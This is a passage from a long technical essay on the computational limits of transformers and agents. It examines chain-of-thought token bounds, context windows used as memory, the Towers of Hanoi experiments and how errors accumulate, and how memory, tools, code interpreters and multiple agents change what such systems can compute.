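Since a transformer can imitate a Turing machine with about one token per step, a proof that finding a route takes at least n² tokens would show that no Turing machine can find one in much less than n² steps. Tomlinson and colleagues call unconditional lower bounds above linear time "virtually nonexistent" for concrete problems in P. Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. A proof that a problem in NP, such as finding a large group of mutual friends, needs more tokens than that would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

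Deriving a token bound from a time bound doesn't help much either. A Turing machine needs about n² steps to simulate a single pass, so this method gives a token bound only for tasks that provably take more than n² steps. For any power of n, the time hierarchy theorem supplies problems that need at least that many steps, but they are artificial ones like D. Even the new lower bound for matrix multiplication is too small to use when measured against the length of the prompt.

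The lack of larger proven minimums is therefore not evidence that short chains exist. For most hard tasks, the fastest known method is the best guide to how many tokens a model needs. For some scheduling and routing problems, every known method takes an enormous number of steps in the worst case.

### The context window as memory

Listing all binary strings of length 20 takes 21 million tokens but hardly any memory. A person doing it by hand would need to keep only the latest string, and a model could in principle do it with a window of 20 tokens.

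The model writes each string with its lowest digit first and marks the last digit. Each new token pushes the oldest one out of the window, so the oldest token left is always the previous string's digit in the place the model is about to fill. The model flips that digit if the newest token has the mark, which means a new string is starting, or if the newest token carries a 1 to the next place. Otherwise the model copies the digit. For k = 3, this turns 000 into 100, then 010, then 110, and so on.

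Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, used the same idea to simulate any Turing machine. Their transformer treats the window as a queue that holds the contents of the machine's tape. It cycles through the tape by reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the end. The model's size and precision stay the same for every input, but the window must grow with the number of tape cells the machine uses, not with the number of steps it takes. Li and Wang also proved the converse, so a transformer with a window of s tokens can compute exactly what a computer with about s cells of memory can, provided that s is at least the length of the input.

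In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program can solve these puzzles with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the warehouse, but no known method always finishes in a polynomial number of steps.

The small window makes the chain longer. Moving the machine's head one cell to the left means cycling the whole tape through the queue, so each step can take as many tokens as the tape has cells. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, the follow-up by Li and Wang, reduces this number by dividing the tape among several queues of increasing length. Cells near the head are in short queues, which the model can cycle through quickly, and it seldom has to move anything into or out of the long ones.

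A model can also save space by writing summaries, as in Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiment. To imitate a Turing machine, it writes out the current contents of the tape from time to time and continues from that text alone. If the model summarises after every step, it spends nearly all its tokens on summaries, and if it waits too long, the context window fills up. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore make the text between summaries about as long as the summary before it.

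| Construction | The window must grow with | Tokens for t steps on s cells |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Time | About t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, without summaries | Time | About t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Space | About t |
| Li and Wang | Space | About t × s |
| *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* | Space | t × a small power of s |

Ignoring constant factors, suppose a computation takes a million steps and uses 1,000 cells. A model that keeps its whole chain in view needs a window of a million tokens. With Li and Wang's original queue, a window of 1,000 is enough, but the chain grows to a billion tokens. With summaries, the model needs a window of a few thousand tokens and a chain of a few million.

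Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that even these results let the window grow, whereas a deployed model's window is fixed. They argue that what such a model can compute depends mainly on how the surrounding software chooses the text that goes into the window. Suppose the software fills the window, has the model replace the text with a short summary, and then feeds in more of the input. This system has only a constant amount of memory, so it can't check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have a command that compresses earlier text in a similar way.

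If the software instead keeps the full text in a queue, gives the model the front of the queue and adds each new token to the back, the system's memory is as long as the input. A window of two tokens is enough for this. If the model has a memory it can read and write freely, the system is Turing-complete.

This doesn't contradict Brösamle and Eckstein, who let the window grow with the memory the task needs. A window of constant size can still hold a lot in practice. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token can carry 17 bits, so a window of a million tokens holds about two megabytes. That is tiny for a computer but plenty for a Sudoku grid or a travel plan. The bigger risk in everyday use is probably that a summary leaves out something the model needs later.

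### What current models can write

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and the same maximum output for its model from September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists a window of up to a million tokens and an output of 64,000 for a smaller model. Reasoning tokens normally count as output, so a model reaches the output limit long before its reasoning could fill the window.

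These budgets are ample for tasks whose proven minimum number of tokens is proportional to the input length. At one token per bit, 128,000 tokens are enough to compute the parity of a string of well over 100,000 bits. Even at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of up to 90 tokens per item, they would cover about 1,400 items.

Long searches, however, can exceed a model's output limit. The hardest of Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudokus took one to nine million tokens, which is 8 to 70 times the maximum output of Claude Fable 5.2. At one token per step, that maximum of 128,000 tokens corresponds to 128,000 steps of a simple machine, which an ordinary processor performs in a fraction of a millisecond. Sikka and Sikka's second reason is therefore sound for a single response to a task that needs a long search or a long answer. It is a better argument than their theorem because it compares the number of tokens the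 task needs with the number the model can write.

But it limits only a single response. A program could call Claude Fable 5.2 repeatedly, giving each call only the last string from the previous response. About 164 full responses would complete the list for k = 20. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, the output would cost about $840 for k = 20 and about $1.3 million for k = 30, though a few lines of code can produce either list.

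## The Towers of Hanoi: experiments with long answers

A model with enough room for a long answer still has to write it without a mistake. To support their doubts about reasoning models, Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment in which Apple researchers gave such models the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution quickly gets longer as disks are added. They write that the puzzle "inherently requires an exponential time computation", like some of their own examples.

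The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, numbered from 1 for the smallest. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, the other n − 1 disks have to be on the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

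Each move is easy to find. Every odd-numbered move takes disk 1 to the next peg, always in the same direction. If n is even, disk 1 goes from the first peg to the second, then the third, then back to the first. If n is odd, it goes the other way. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is.

One can even work out a move without knowing the earlier ones. To find which disk moves at move 12, one halves 12 until the result is odd, then adds one to the number of halvings. This takes two halvings, so disk 3 moves. Each disk always moves round the pegs in the same direction, so the number of moves it has made determines where it is. Finding any single move is therefore a problem in TC0, and the impossibility proofs about one pass don't apply to it. Writing out all the moves takes exponential time, but only because there are so many of them, as with the list of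 strings.

### The Apple study

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on the Towers of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In one, two rows of checkers have to swap places. In another, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In the last, blocks have to be restacked. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

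On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. For the Towers of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their budget left. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well reasoning scales.

The number of moves did not predict which puzzle would be hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Towers of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves, and could go wrong by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer river puzzles in training.

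They also put a solution method for two of the puzzles in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. This is their most surprising result, but the methods weren't easy to follow. The one for checkers is a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. The one for the Towers of Hanoi is recursive. To move eight disks, it first moves seven, which means first moving six, and so on, and the model has to remember where it is in these nested tasks. To follow the rule about disk 1 instead, the model needs only the previous move and the current position.

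### The dispute

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), mostly written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. According to the AI news site The Decoder, Lawsen meant it as a joke and was surprised that people took it seriously. The paper contains errors, but some of its points are easy to check.

It first argued that the models ran out of tokens. An early version assumed that they would write out the whole list of moves again at every step, in which case 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven disks. But readers pointed out that the models don't do this. At about ten tokens per move, a single list for eight disks takes roughly 2,550 tokens, and even a list for twelve disks fits within the limit. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the tests with more than twelve disks and added that with eight disks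 the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. So the token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks. Lawsen now suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He cites an output in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some short answers, but it doesn't explain why a model makes an illegal move a sixth of the way through the list.

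The second point is correct. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases and noted that the models had already failed with three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. In a related argument quoted by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks why one should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data anyway. A model that writes the program has produced a correct method, perhaps from memory, but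 other software then carries out the 32,767 moves.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls the Apple study "basically correct" and sees it as another case of neural networks failing on problems unlike those in their training data. That claim is about what models learn, so it doesn't support the limit that Sikka and Sikka need, which is based on counting operations. Their threshold is nearly 900,000 operations even for a 17-token prompt to a small model, while solving the puzzle with eight disks takes 255 easy moves. The models in the Apple study failed at move counts thousands of times below that threshold.

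### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability p, independently of the other moves, and never corrects a mistake. Then it gets all T moves in a list right with probability p^T.

| Accuracy per move | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | Practically zero |
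| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 35% |

At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, the model's chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle is less than one in 10^455. For an even chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves, and for a 95 per cent chance, about one in 20 million.

A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a sharp collapse in accuracy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking models for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and varying the number of moves. The disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as in the Apple study, following the curve expected from many small random errors.

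Shojaee and colleagues reject a similar explanation. They removed the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's output by making it always pick the most likely token, and it did slightly worse. With eight disks, its accuracy fell from 18.2 per cent to zero. But a model without randomness can still make mistakes at some steps, so this doesn't rule out an accumulation of errors.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all the Apple results, though. If a first error at around move 45 means an error rate of one in 45, a model should solve five disks only half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always did. So the rate must have been higher with more disks. One reason may be that a list of moves doesn't record where the disks are. To know which peg disk 5 is on, the model has to find the latest move of disk 5, and Kraus and colleagues identified finding the latest occurrence of something as one of the two obstacles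 for longer inputs.

The kind of error also depends on the puzzle. In *LEAD* (2026), when OpenAI's o4-mini made a mistake in the Towers of Hanoi, it had usually chosen the wrong move. In the checkers puzzle, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the new board wrongly, especially where there were long rows of the same colour. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi are numbered, which makes a position much easier to copy.

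### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin got language models through all 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks by asking for only one move per call (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of all the disks and the rule for finding the next move. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, which a program put into the next prompt, so no call included a long history.

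Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often different models got a single move wrong. The error rate hardly changed as they added disks, and small models without reasoning did about as well as more advanced reasoning models. The team chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, mainly because of its cost. It made an error on the order of once in 1,000 moves, which is far too often for this task.

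To fix this, the program asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If the first replies are right, right, wrong and right, the score is 3–1, so the program asks again, and another right answer settles it. If each reply is right with probability p and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

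where k is the required lead. This is for the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with each other. With p at 99.9 per cent, it gives:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance of completing 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

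Voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. When the model was tested twice on the same 10,000 random moves, it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were much harder than others. At move 10,241, disk 2 had to go onto disk 13. Several replies instead moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of a tall stack, apparently because the model had read the stack from the wrong end. The program needed 18 votes to settle that move.

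To reduce such shared errors, it also threw away every reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Around 10 per cent of replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive.

Three votes per move add up to more than 3.1 million calls. A short reply took 256 tokens, so at OpenAI's list price of $1.60 per million output tokens, the replies alone would have cost at least about $1,300. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

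The researchers gave the models a good deal of help. They divided the task into single moves, decided what information each call needed and supplied the rule about disk 1, in the version for an even number of disks. Meyerson and colleagues say that models most often suggest this rule when they aren't given one, but in the experiment the models didn't have to come up with it. Cognizant's summary of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes it as "flawless execution of a known plan".

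In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let the models break the task into steps. GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into simpler ones, using votes to choose how to split them and how to combine the results. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. That is encouraging, but the way to break up a multiplication is well known, and for many real tasks finding suitable steps may be the hard part.

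### A failed test and a theorem

Theorem 1 is meant to cover agents such as Meyerson and colleagues' system, and Sikka and Sikka place the Towers of Hanoi well beyond the theorem's limit. The run with twenty disks is therefore a counterexample to the theorem as they word it.

Solving the puzzle at one size wouldn't contradict a properly stated worst-case theorem, which would allow a system to succeed at any particular size. Any system runs out of time or money at some number of disks. Thirty disks, for example, take over a billion moves and, if each move requires a lead of four votes, more than four billion model calls.

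The Apple results can't prove such a theorem either, because they come from only a few trained models and a few prompts. Changing the prompt, how the task was divided into steps and how errors were handled was enough to get from eight disks to twenty, with a model that was small by 2025 standards. Experiments can measure how often a given system makes mistakes, which the complexity results don't predict.

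### Long tasks in 2026

Most recent tests use practical tasks, where even a single step can be hard. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) gave six models long command-line tasks and divided each task into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the six, about 74 per cent. Over six segments, the gap widened to 47 against 16 per cent, close to what p^T gives.

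The software a model runs in also affects its performance. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one type of task, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 13-stage chains was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

A model can do much of an everyday computer task and still fail to complete it. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10 per cent of those that took well over two hours. With credit for partial progress, both models scored about 49 per cent overall.

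Errors can also become more frequent during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Larger models did better, but none was perfect, so the study concludes that every model must eventually fall below any required level of reliability as tasks get longer. That follows only if nothing corrects the errors. Voting corrected them in the Towers of Hanoi, where every move has one right answer and the program can count identical replies. Two good replies to a customer's email will hardly ever be identical, so an agent doing that kind of work needs some other way to compare them.

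## Evaluating an expression with memory and tools: what an agent can compute

The system that got a small model through a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi was an agent, and the Sikka paper's theorem covers agents as well as models. Sikka and Sikka describe agents as systems that make decisions and pursue goals on their own, such as buying products, filing taxes and managing industrial equipment. A model can't do any of these just by writing text, so these agents must have tools, such as software that places the order or sends the form.

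The paper's argument treats an agent as if it were a model working alone. In their discussion, Sikka and Sikka mention composite systems as one way to reduce the limitations, and Vishal Sikka went further when he told Wired that added components can overcome a model's limits. If he is right, the theorem can't hold for agents that have those components.

### One operation at a time

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition of an agent. The agent's memory is a piece of text that initially contains only the input. A decision model reads the memory and chooses what to do next, and an execution model does it. Simple programs fetch the piece of memory that the execution model needs, write its result back, check whether to stop, and produce the final output.

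Here is how such an agent, with GLM4.5-air as both models, worked out 15/5 + 19/3:

| Round | Memory | Decision model chooses | Execution model receives | Execution model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 / 5 + 19 / 3 | The division on the left | 15 / 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 19 / 3 | The remaining division | 19 / 3 | The fraction 19/3 |
| 3 | 3 + the fraction 19/3 | The addition | 3 + 19/3 | 28/3 |

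This took six model calls. The programs didn't do any arithmetic, choose the order of operations or check anything. If the execution model had returned 4 for 15/5, the program would have written 4 into the memory, and the agent's final answer would have been 31/3.

An expression with 30 operators takes 60 calls. The execution model still receives only two numbers and an operator each time, but the decision model has to process the whole expression.

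### Why a fixed model fails and the agent doesn't

Qiao and colleagues proved that no single transformer with fixed precision can correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought.

In the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1, and so on, each extra "+ 1" changes the answer, so the model must produce a different output for each sum. Rounding eventually prevents this. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its vectors through an angle, and with a fixed number of digits the rounded angles start to repeat. Attention weights also round to zero in a long enough text. Roughly speaking, two sums of different lengths must then eventually produce the same output, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

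The same proof covers every task in which repeating part of the input more often always gives a new answer.

An agent built from fixed-precision transformers doesn't have this limit. Qiao and colleagues proved that for every Turing machine there is an agent that gives the same output whenever the machine stops. The agent's memory contains the tape, with the machine's state written just before the cell under the head.

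Take the machine that counts in binary, with the lowest digit first. Suppose the tape is #10, which stands for 1, and the head is on the 1 in the state "add". The next two steps look like this:

| Memory | Piece that the program cuts out | What the execution model returns |
|---|---|---|
| # [add] 1 0 | # [add] 1 | # 0 [add] |
| # 0 [add] 0 | 0 [add] 0 | [back] 0 1 |
| # [back] 0 1 | | |

The tape now reads #01, which stands for 2. In each round, the execution model's input is the state, the symbol under the head and the symbol to the left of it, however long the tape is. The model only has to look up one rule. The decision model reads the whole memory, but only to check whether the halting state appears there, and a fixed-precision transformer can do that for a memory of any length.

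The transformers need more width for a Turing machine with more rules, but not for a longer input. The connecting programs only search, cut and paste, and they are the same for every Turing machine. One transformer can serve in both roles if an extra token in the prompt marks the current role.

This is consistent with the proofs that a transformer with a chain of thought can run any program, because in those proofs the model changes as the computation gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow, Brösamle and Eckstein add layers, and Li and Wang widen the context window. For any maximum length, they can supply a transformer that works, but a longer computation may need a different one. Qiao and colleagues use the same transformer for all lengths. In their agent, only the memory grows, and it is outside the transformer.

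The negative half of the result probably matters little in practice, because 16-bit numbers are precise enough for Brösamle and Eckstein's construction at any realistic length.

Qiao and colleagues also considered transformers with unlimited precision. Changing any one token except the last in an n-token input changes the scores an L-layer transformer uses to choose its next token by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1) / n, which approaches zero as n grows. In arithmetic, however, changing one digit has to change the answer. On very long inputs, the model can therefore score the right token only slightly higher than a wrong one, and a program that picks tokens with some randomness will often pick a wrong one.

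Here too, the lengths are far from realistic. With the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, (ln n)^27 / n doesn't drop below 1 until n is about 10^57. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without the required margin.

### The test on 1,300 expressions

They also tested three models on arithmetic, using 100 expressions for each of 13 lengths between 1 and 30 operators. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and could write up to 1,024 tokens. In the other, the same model played both roles in an agent and could write up to 512 tokens per call.

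At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 points for Qwen3-8B and 35 points for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single response, or did worse. These are the totals for GLM4.5-air over all lengths:

| | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Wrong order or wrong arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
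| Response cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |

The agent made far fewer mathematical errors but more formatting errors, because each call is another chance to break the required format. Each call is also another chance to make an arithmetic error. If each of 60 calls is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing corrects mistakes, the agent gets about 55 per cent of the expressions right. The agent did not use voting, as the Towers of Hanoi experiment did. Voting might have helped a good deal here, since every operation has one correct result.

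The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because for 30 operators it could write up to 30,720 tokens in total, 30 times as many as the single response. GLM4.5-air seldom reached the limit, judging by its 11 failures of format or length, but a larger allowance might have let it check its work.

The test measures how reliably three existing models do the same task in one long response and in many short ones. It doesn't illustrate the theorem, because an expression with 30 operators is far too short for rounding to make two inputs indistinguishable, and a transformer with suitable weights could evaluate it with a chain of thought. Qiao and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

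### A language model as a processor

The idea that a model with a memory can run any program is older. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing any of its 540 billion weights. A small program connected the model to a dictionary, a memory that stores a value under each name.

The system simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. This one has only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state. The prompt for state A amounts to an instruction to leave the symbol unchanged, move right, and then switch to state B if the symbol was 0 or stay in A if it was 1. At each step, the program inserts the current symbol into the prompt, the model replies with the instruction that applies, and the program updates the dictionary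 accordingly. The prompt never includes the rest of the tape or the number of the current cell.

The proof consists of testing the model. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 prompts can occur. Schuurmans switched off the randomness in the model's output, ran all 29 and got the right reply each time. As long as the model keeps giving these replies and the dictionary has room, the simulation will be correct.

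Schuurmans limited the connecting program to what a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as matching patterns and adding 1 to a number, to make sure that the computing power didn't come from the program.

Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM was harder to control than the proof suggests. It couldn't reliably follow "if, then, else" rules, so Schuurmans reduced them to "if, then". A universal machine with only six states would have needed three conditions in each prompt, and Schuurmans couldn't get that to work without adding states.

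*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removed the dictionary. In this version, an unaided model simulates a universal Turing machine through a chain of thought of unlimited length, using its own text as memory, organised as a circular queue. Cui and colleagues' objection about fixed-size context windows applies here too.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Neural Paging*, restated Schuurmans' result with an explicit count of operations. They divide the tape into blocks of B tokens, each labelled with an address, and keep the blocks in an external store. At each step, the agent fetches the block that contains the head, applies the rule and puts the block back. Attention within a block takes about B² operations, so t steps take about t × B². With blocks of 100 tokens, a million steps take about 10 billion attention operations, no matter how much is in the store.

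Chen and Liu's proof assumes that the agent can always fetch a block by its exact address. Many agents instead search their memory for passages that resemble a query, which Chen and Liu note is a different kind of retrieval. One wrong block could spoil every later step of the simulation. They tested their ideas for managing the window on artificial sequences of memory requests, not on working agents.

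What an agent can compute also depends on how it can use its memory. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyses agents that break a task into subtasks, finish each one and return to the task above it. These include ReAct, a widely used design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. If each task can have only a limited number of subtasks and the agent can't go back to finished ones, the agent is no more powerful than a machine whose only unlimited memory is a stack. Such a machine can check that brackets match, but it can't check that a text consists of some number of a's, followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's.

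These agents can also repeat a lot of work. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. To find the 30th, an agent without access to finished subtasks works out the 28th number once for the 29th and again for the 30th, and it repeats the earlier numbers in the same way, for a total of more than 1.6 million subtasks. An agent that can look up its earlier results needs only 30. Viriyasuthee proved that lookup restores full computing power, provided that the agent has an unlimited number of labels for its past results. A ReAct agent that can read and write files already has, in effect, this ability.

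### Which tools add power

An agent may also have a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies which kinds of tools let a model solve problems it could not solve without them. Unlike transformers, recurrent models read a text once and carry a fixed-size summary from token to token.

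If a tool has a limited number of possible states and a fixed list of commands and replies, a slightly larger model can do without it by tracking the tool's state itself. A pocket calculator that stores two eight-digit numbers has about 10^16 states, which fit into 54 bits. A model with 54 more bits of memory, plus a few for bookkeeping, could produce the same output without the calculator. Such a calculator therefore adds no theoretical computing power, although it may prevent many mistakes.

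With a tape, a small recurrent model can run any program, even if it can only read a cell, write to it and move one cell left or right.

Zubić and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of deciding whether two strings of n bits are the same. A model without tools must store the whole first string. To distinguish all 2^n possible strings, it needs a different state for each, which requires at least n bits of memory. With a tape, one small model can compare strings of any length by marking off one pair of bits at a time.

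The agent still needs the memory, but the tape provides it outside the model. The number of tool calls grows with the length of the strings.

Zubić and colleagues don't classify the tools in today's products, and they leave transformers to later work. But Schuurmans points out that a model with a limited context window and no randomness is also a machine with a fixed number of states, so the argument about calculators should apply to it too. A code interpreter that can save files resembles the tape, as long as it has disk space left.

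### Cubic work from a few lines of code

With a code interpreter, the model doesn't even have to carry out the steps. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, one of the tasks that Sikka and Sikka consider too complex for a model, fits into four lines of Python:

```
for k in range(n):
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n):
            d[i][j] = min(d[i][j], d[i][k] + d[k][j])
```

Here d is the table of distances between n places. The model writes the same 60 or so tokens for 100 places as for 10,000, though the interpreter makes a million checks for 100 places and a trillion for 10,000. If the model made the checks itself in a chain of thought, at one token per check, 100 places would take about eight times the maximum output of Claude Fable 5.2.

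Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, call this token efficiency. One of their examples is a system of n linear equations in n unknowns. A model can solve it with a single call to a standard library, while writing out every step of the elimination takes a number of tokens that grows with n³. They conclude that for any token limit, a model that can run code can solve some problems that are too long for a model to work through in writing.

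These savings depend on where the data are. A table of distances between 1,000 places has a million entries. If the model has to copy them into the program, it writes over a million tokens before the interpreter can start. The program stays short only if it can read the table from a file or compute the entries from a rule.

As with matrix multiplication, a critic could reply that the three loops show only that one method is cubic. The problem D from the time hierarchy theorem is a better test. Raising the limit on its simulation from n^2.5 to n^4 steps makes it a problem that provably takes more than cubic time. A short program can still solve it by running the simulation and giving the opposite answer. For an input of 100 symbols, the simulation takes at most 100 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. So an agent that writes this program correctly can solve a problem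 of the type that, according to Theorem 1, makes agents hallucinate.

The time hierarchy theorem still applies to an agent and its interpreter as a whole, so some problems that can be solved with more time can't be solved by an agent that must finish within a given time. That limit depends on the computer and how long the user is willing to wait, not on N² × d.

Lin and Xu also measured how much an interpreter helps in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems while it could run Python, and compared it with the ordinary model working in text alone. Each model had 256 tries at each of 512 very hard competition problems from the Omni-MATH set. Of the 512 problems, 15.4 per cent were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8 per cent only by the text-only model.

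The interpreter helped even where there was little to calculate. Lin and Xu had another model rate how far standard computation could solve each problem. On the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with code was still ahead by about 9 per cent. In one geometry problem, it derived an equation by reasoning, then wrote a program to search all the relevant pairs of values for solutions.

Some of the gain may come from the extra training, which the text-only model in this comparison didn't have. A problem also counted as solved if at least one of 256 tries succeeded, so the figures show what the model can solve but give little indication of how often it does.

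### Several models together

Sikka and Sikka concede that several models together can do more than one. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) qualify this claim in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They model each agent as a transformer that reads an equal share of the input, writes tokens and sends messages to the others. They prove that a single agent can do the work of the whole team by playing each member in turn, and that the total work stays the same up to a constant factor.

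A team can still save time. Suppose 32 agents have to follow a ball through 1,024 swaps of cups. Each agent combines 32 swaps into one rearrangement of the cups, and then neighbours merge their results in pairs over five rounds. Ignoring constant factors, this takes 37 sequential steps, whereas one agent alone takes 1,024.

How much a team saves depends on the task:

| Task, with N items and w agents | Steps in a row | Messages |
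|---|---|---|
| Finding one entry in a list | A fixed number, as for one agent | A fixed number |
| Following a ball through N swaps | About N/w + log w, down from N | About w |
| A chain of k look-ups | About k, as for one agent | About k |

"Who is the boss of the friend of George?" is a chain of two look-ups. One agent may have the fact about George's friend and another the fact about that person's boss, but the second look-up can't start until the first has finished. Adding agents doesn't speed this up, and they have to exchange messages that a single agent wouldn't need. However, several agents can handle a longer list of facts, because each has to fit only its own share into its context window.

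Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried these methods with two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. On PARITY, the 70-billion model did better when its copies merged their results in pairs than when each copy worked on the whole string and they took a majority vote, especially with long strings. On chains of look-ups, passing the question from agent to agent usually beat a majority vote, but not always on the shortest chains, which had four look-ups.

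Voting on complete answers also has a theoretical limit. If each agent can write only about log N tokens, the number of voters needed to compute PARITY grows exponentially with some power of N. Voting worked in the Towers of Hanoi because the agents voted on one easy move at a time.

The concession is therefore right about speed and about the length of the input, but not about which problems models can solve in principle.

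### Model, tool or system

The agent's computational power in Schuurmans' experiment did not depend on using a language model. Only the model applied the rules, but a table with 29 rows could have replaced all 540 billion of its weights. Schuurmans' proof requires a component that follows 29 simple rules without error, and a language model is a computationally demanding and rather fragile way to provide one.

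The case for the tool is stronger. Zubić and colleagues conclude that the tool's memory and commands determine whether the tool adds power, whichever model uses it. A code interpreter can run any program without a model, so a model with one can compute anything a computer can. But something else has to supply the program. If someone asks in plain English for the best delivery routes, a component has to turn that request into code, and neither the interpreter nor the table with 29 rows can do that.

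The computational power of Qiao and colleagues' agent comes from the whole system. Only the model chooses the next operation, but without the memory it is just a fixed transformer with rounding errors.

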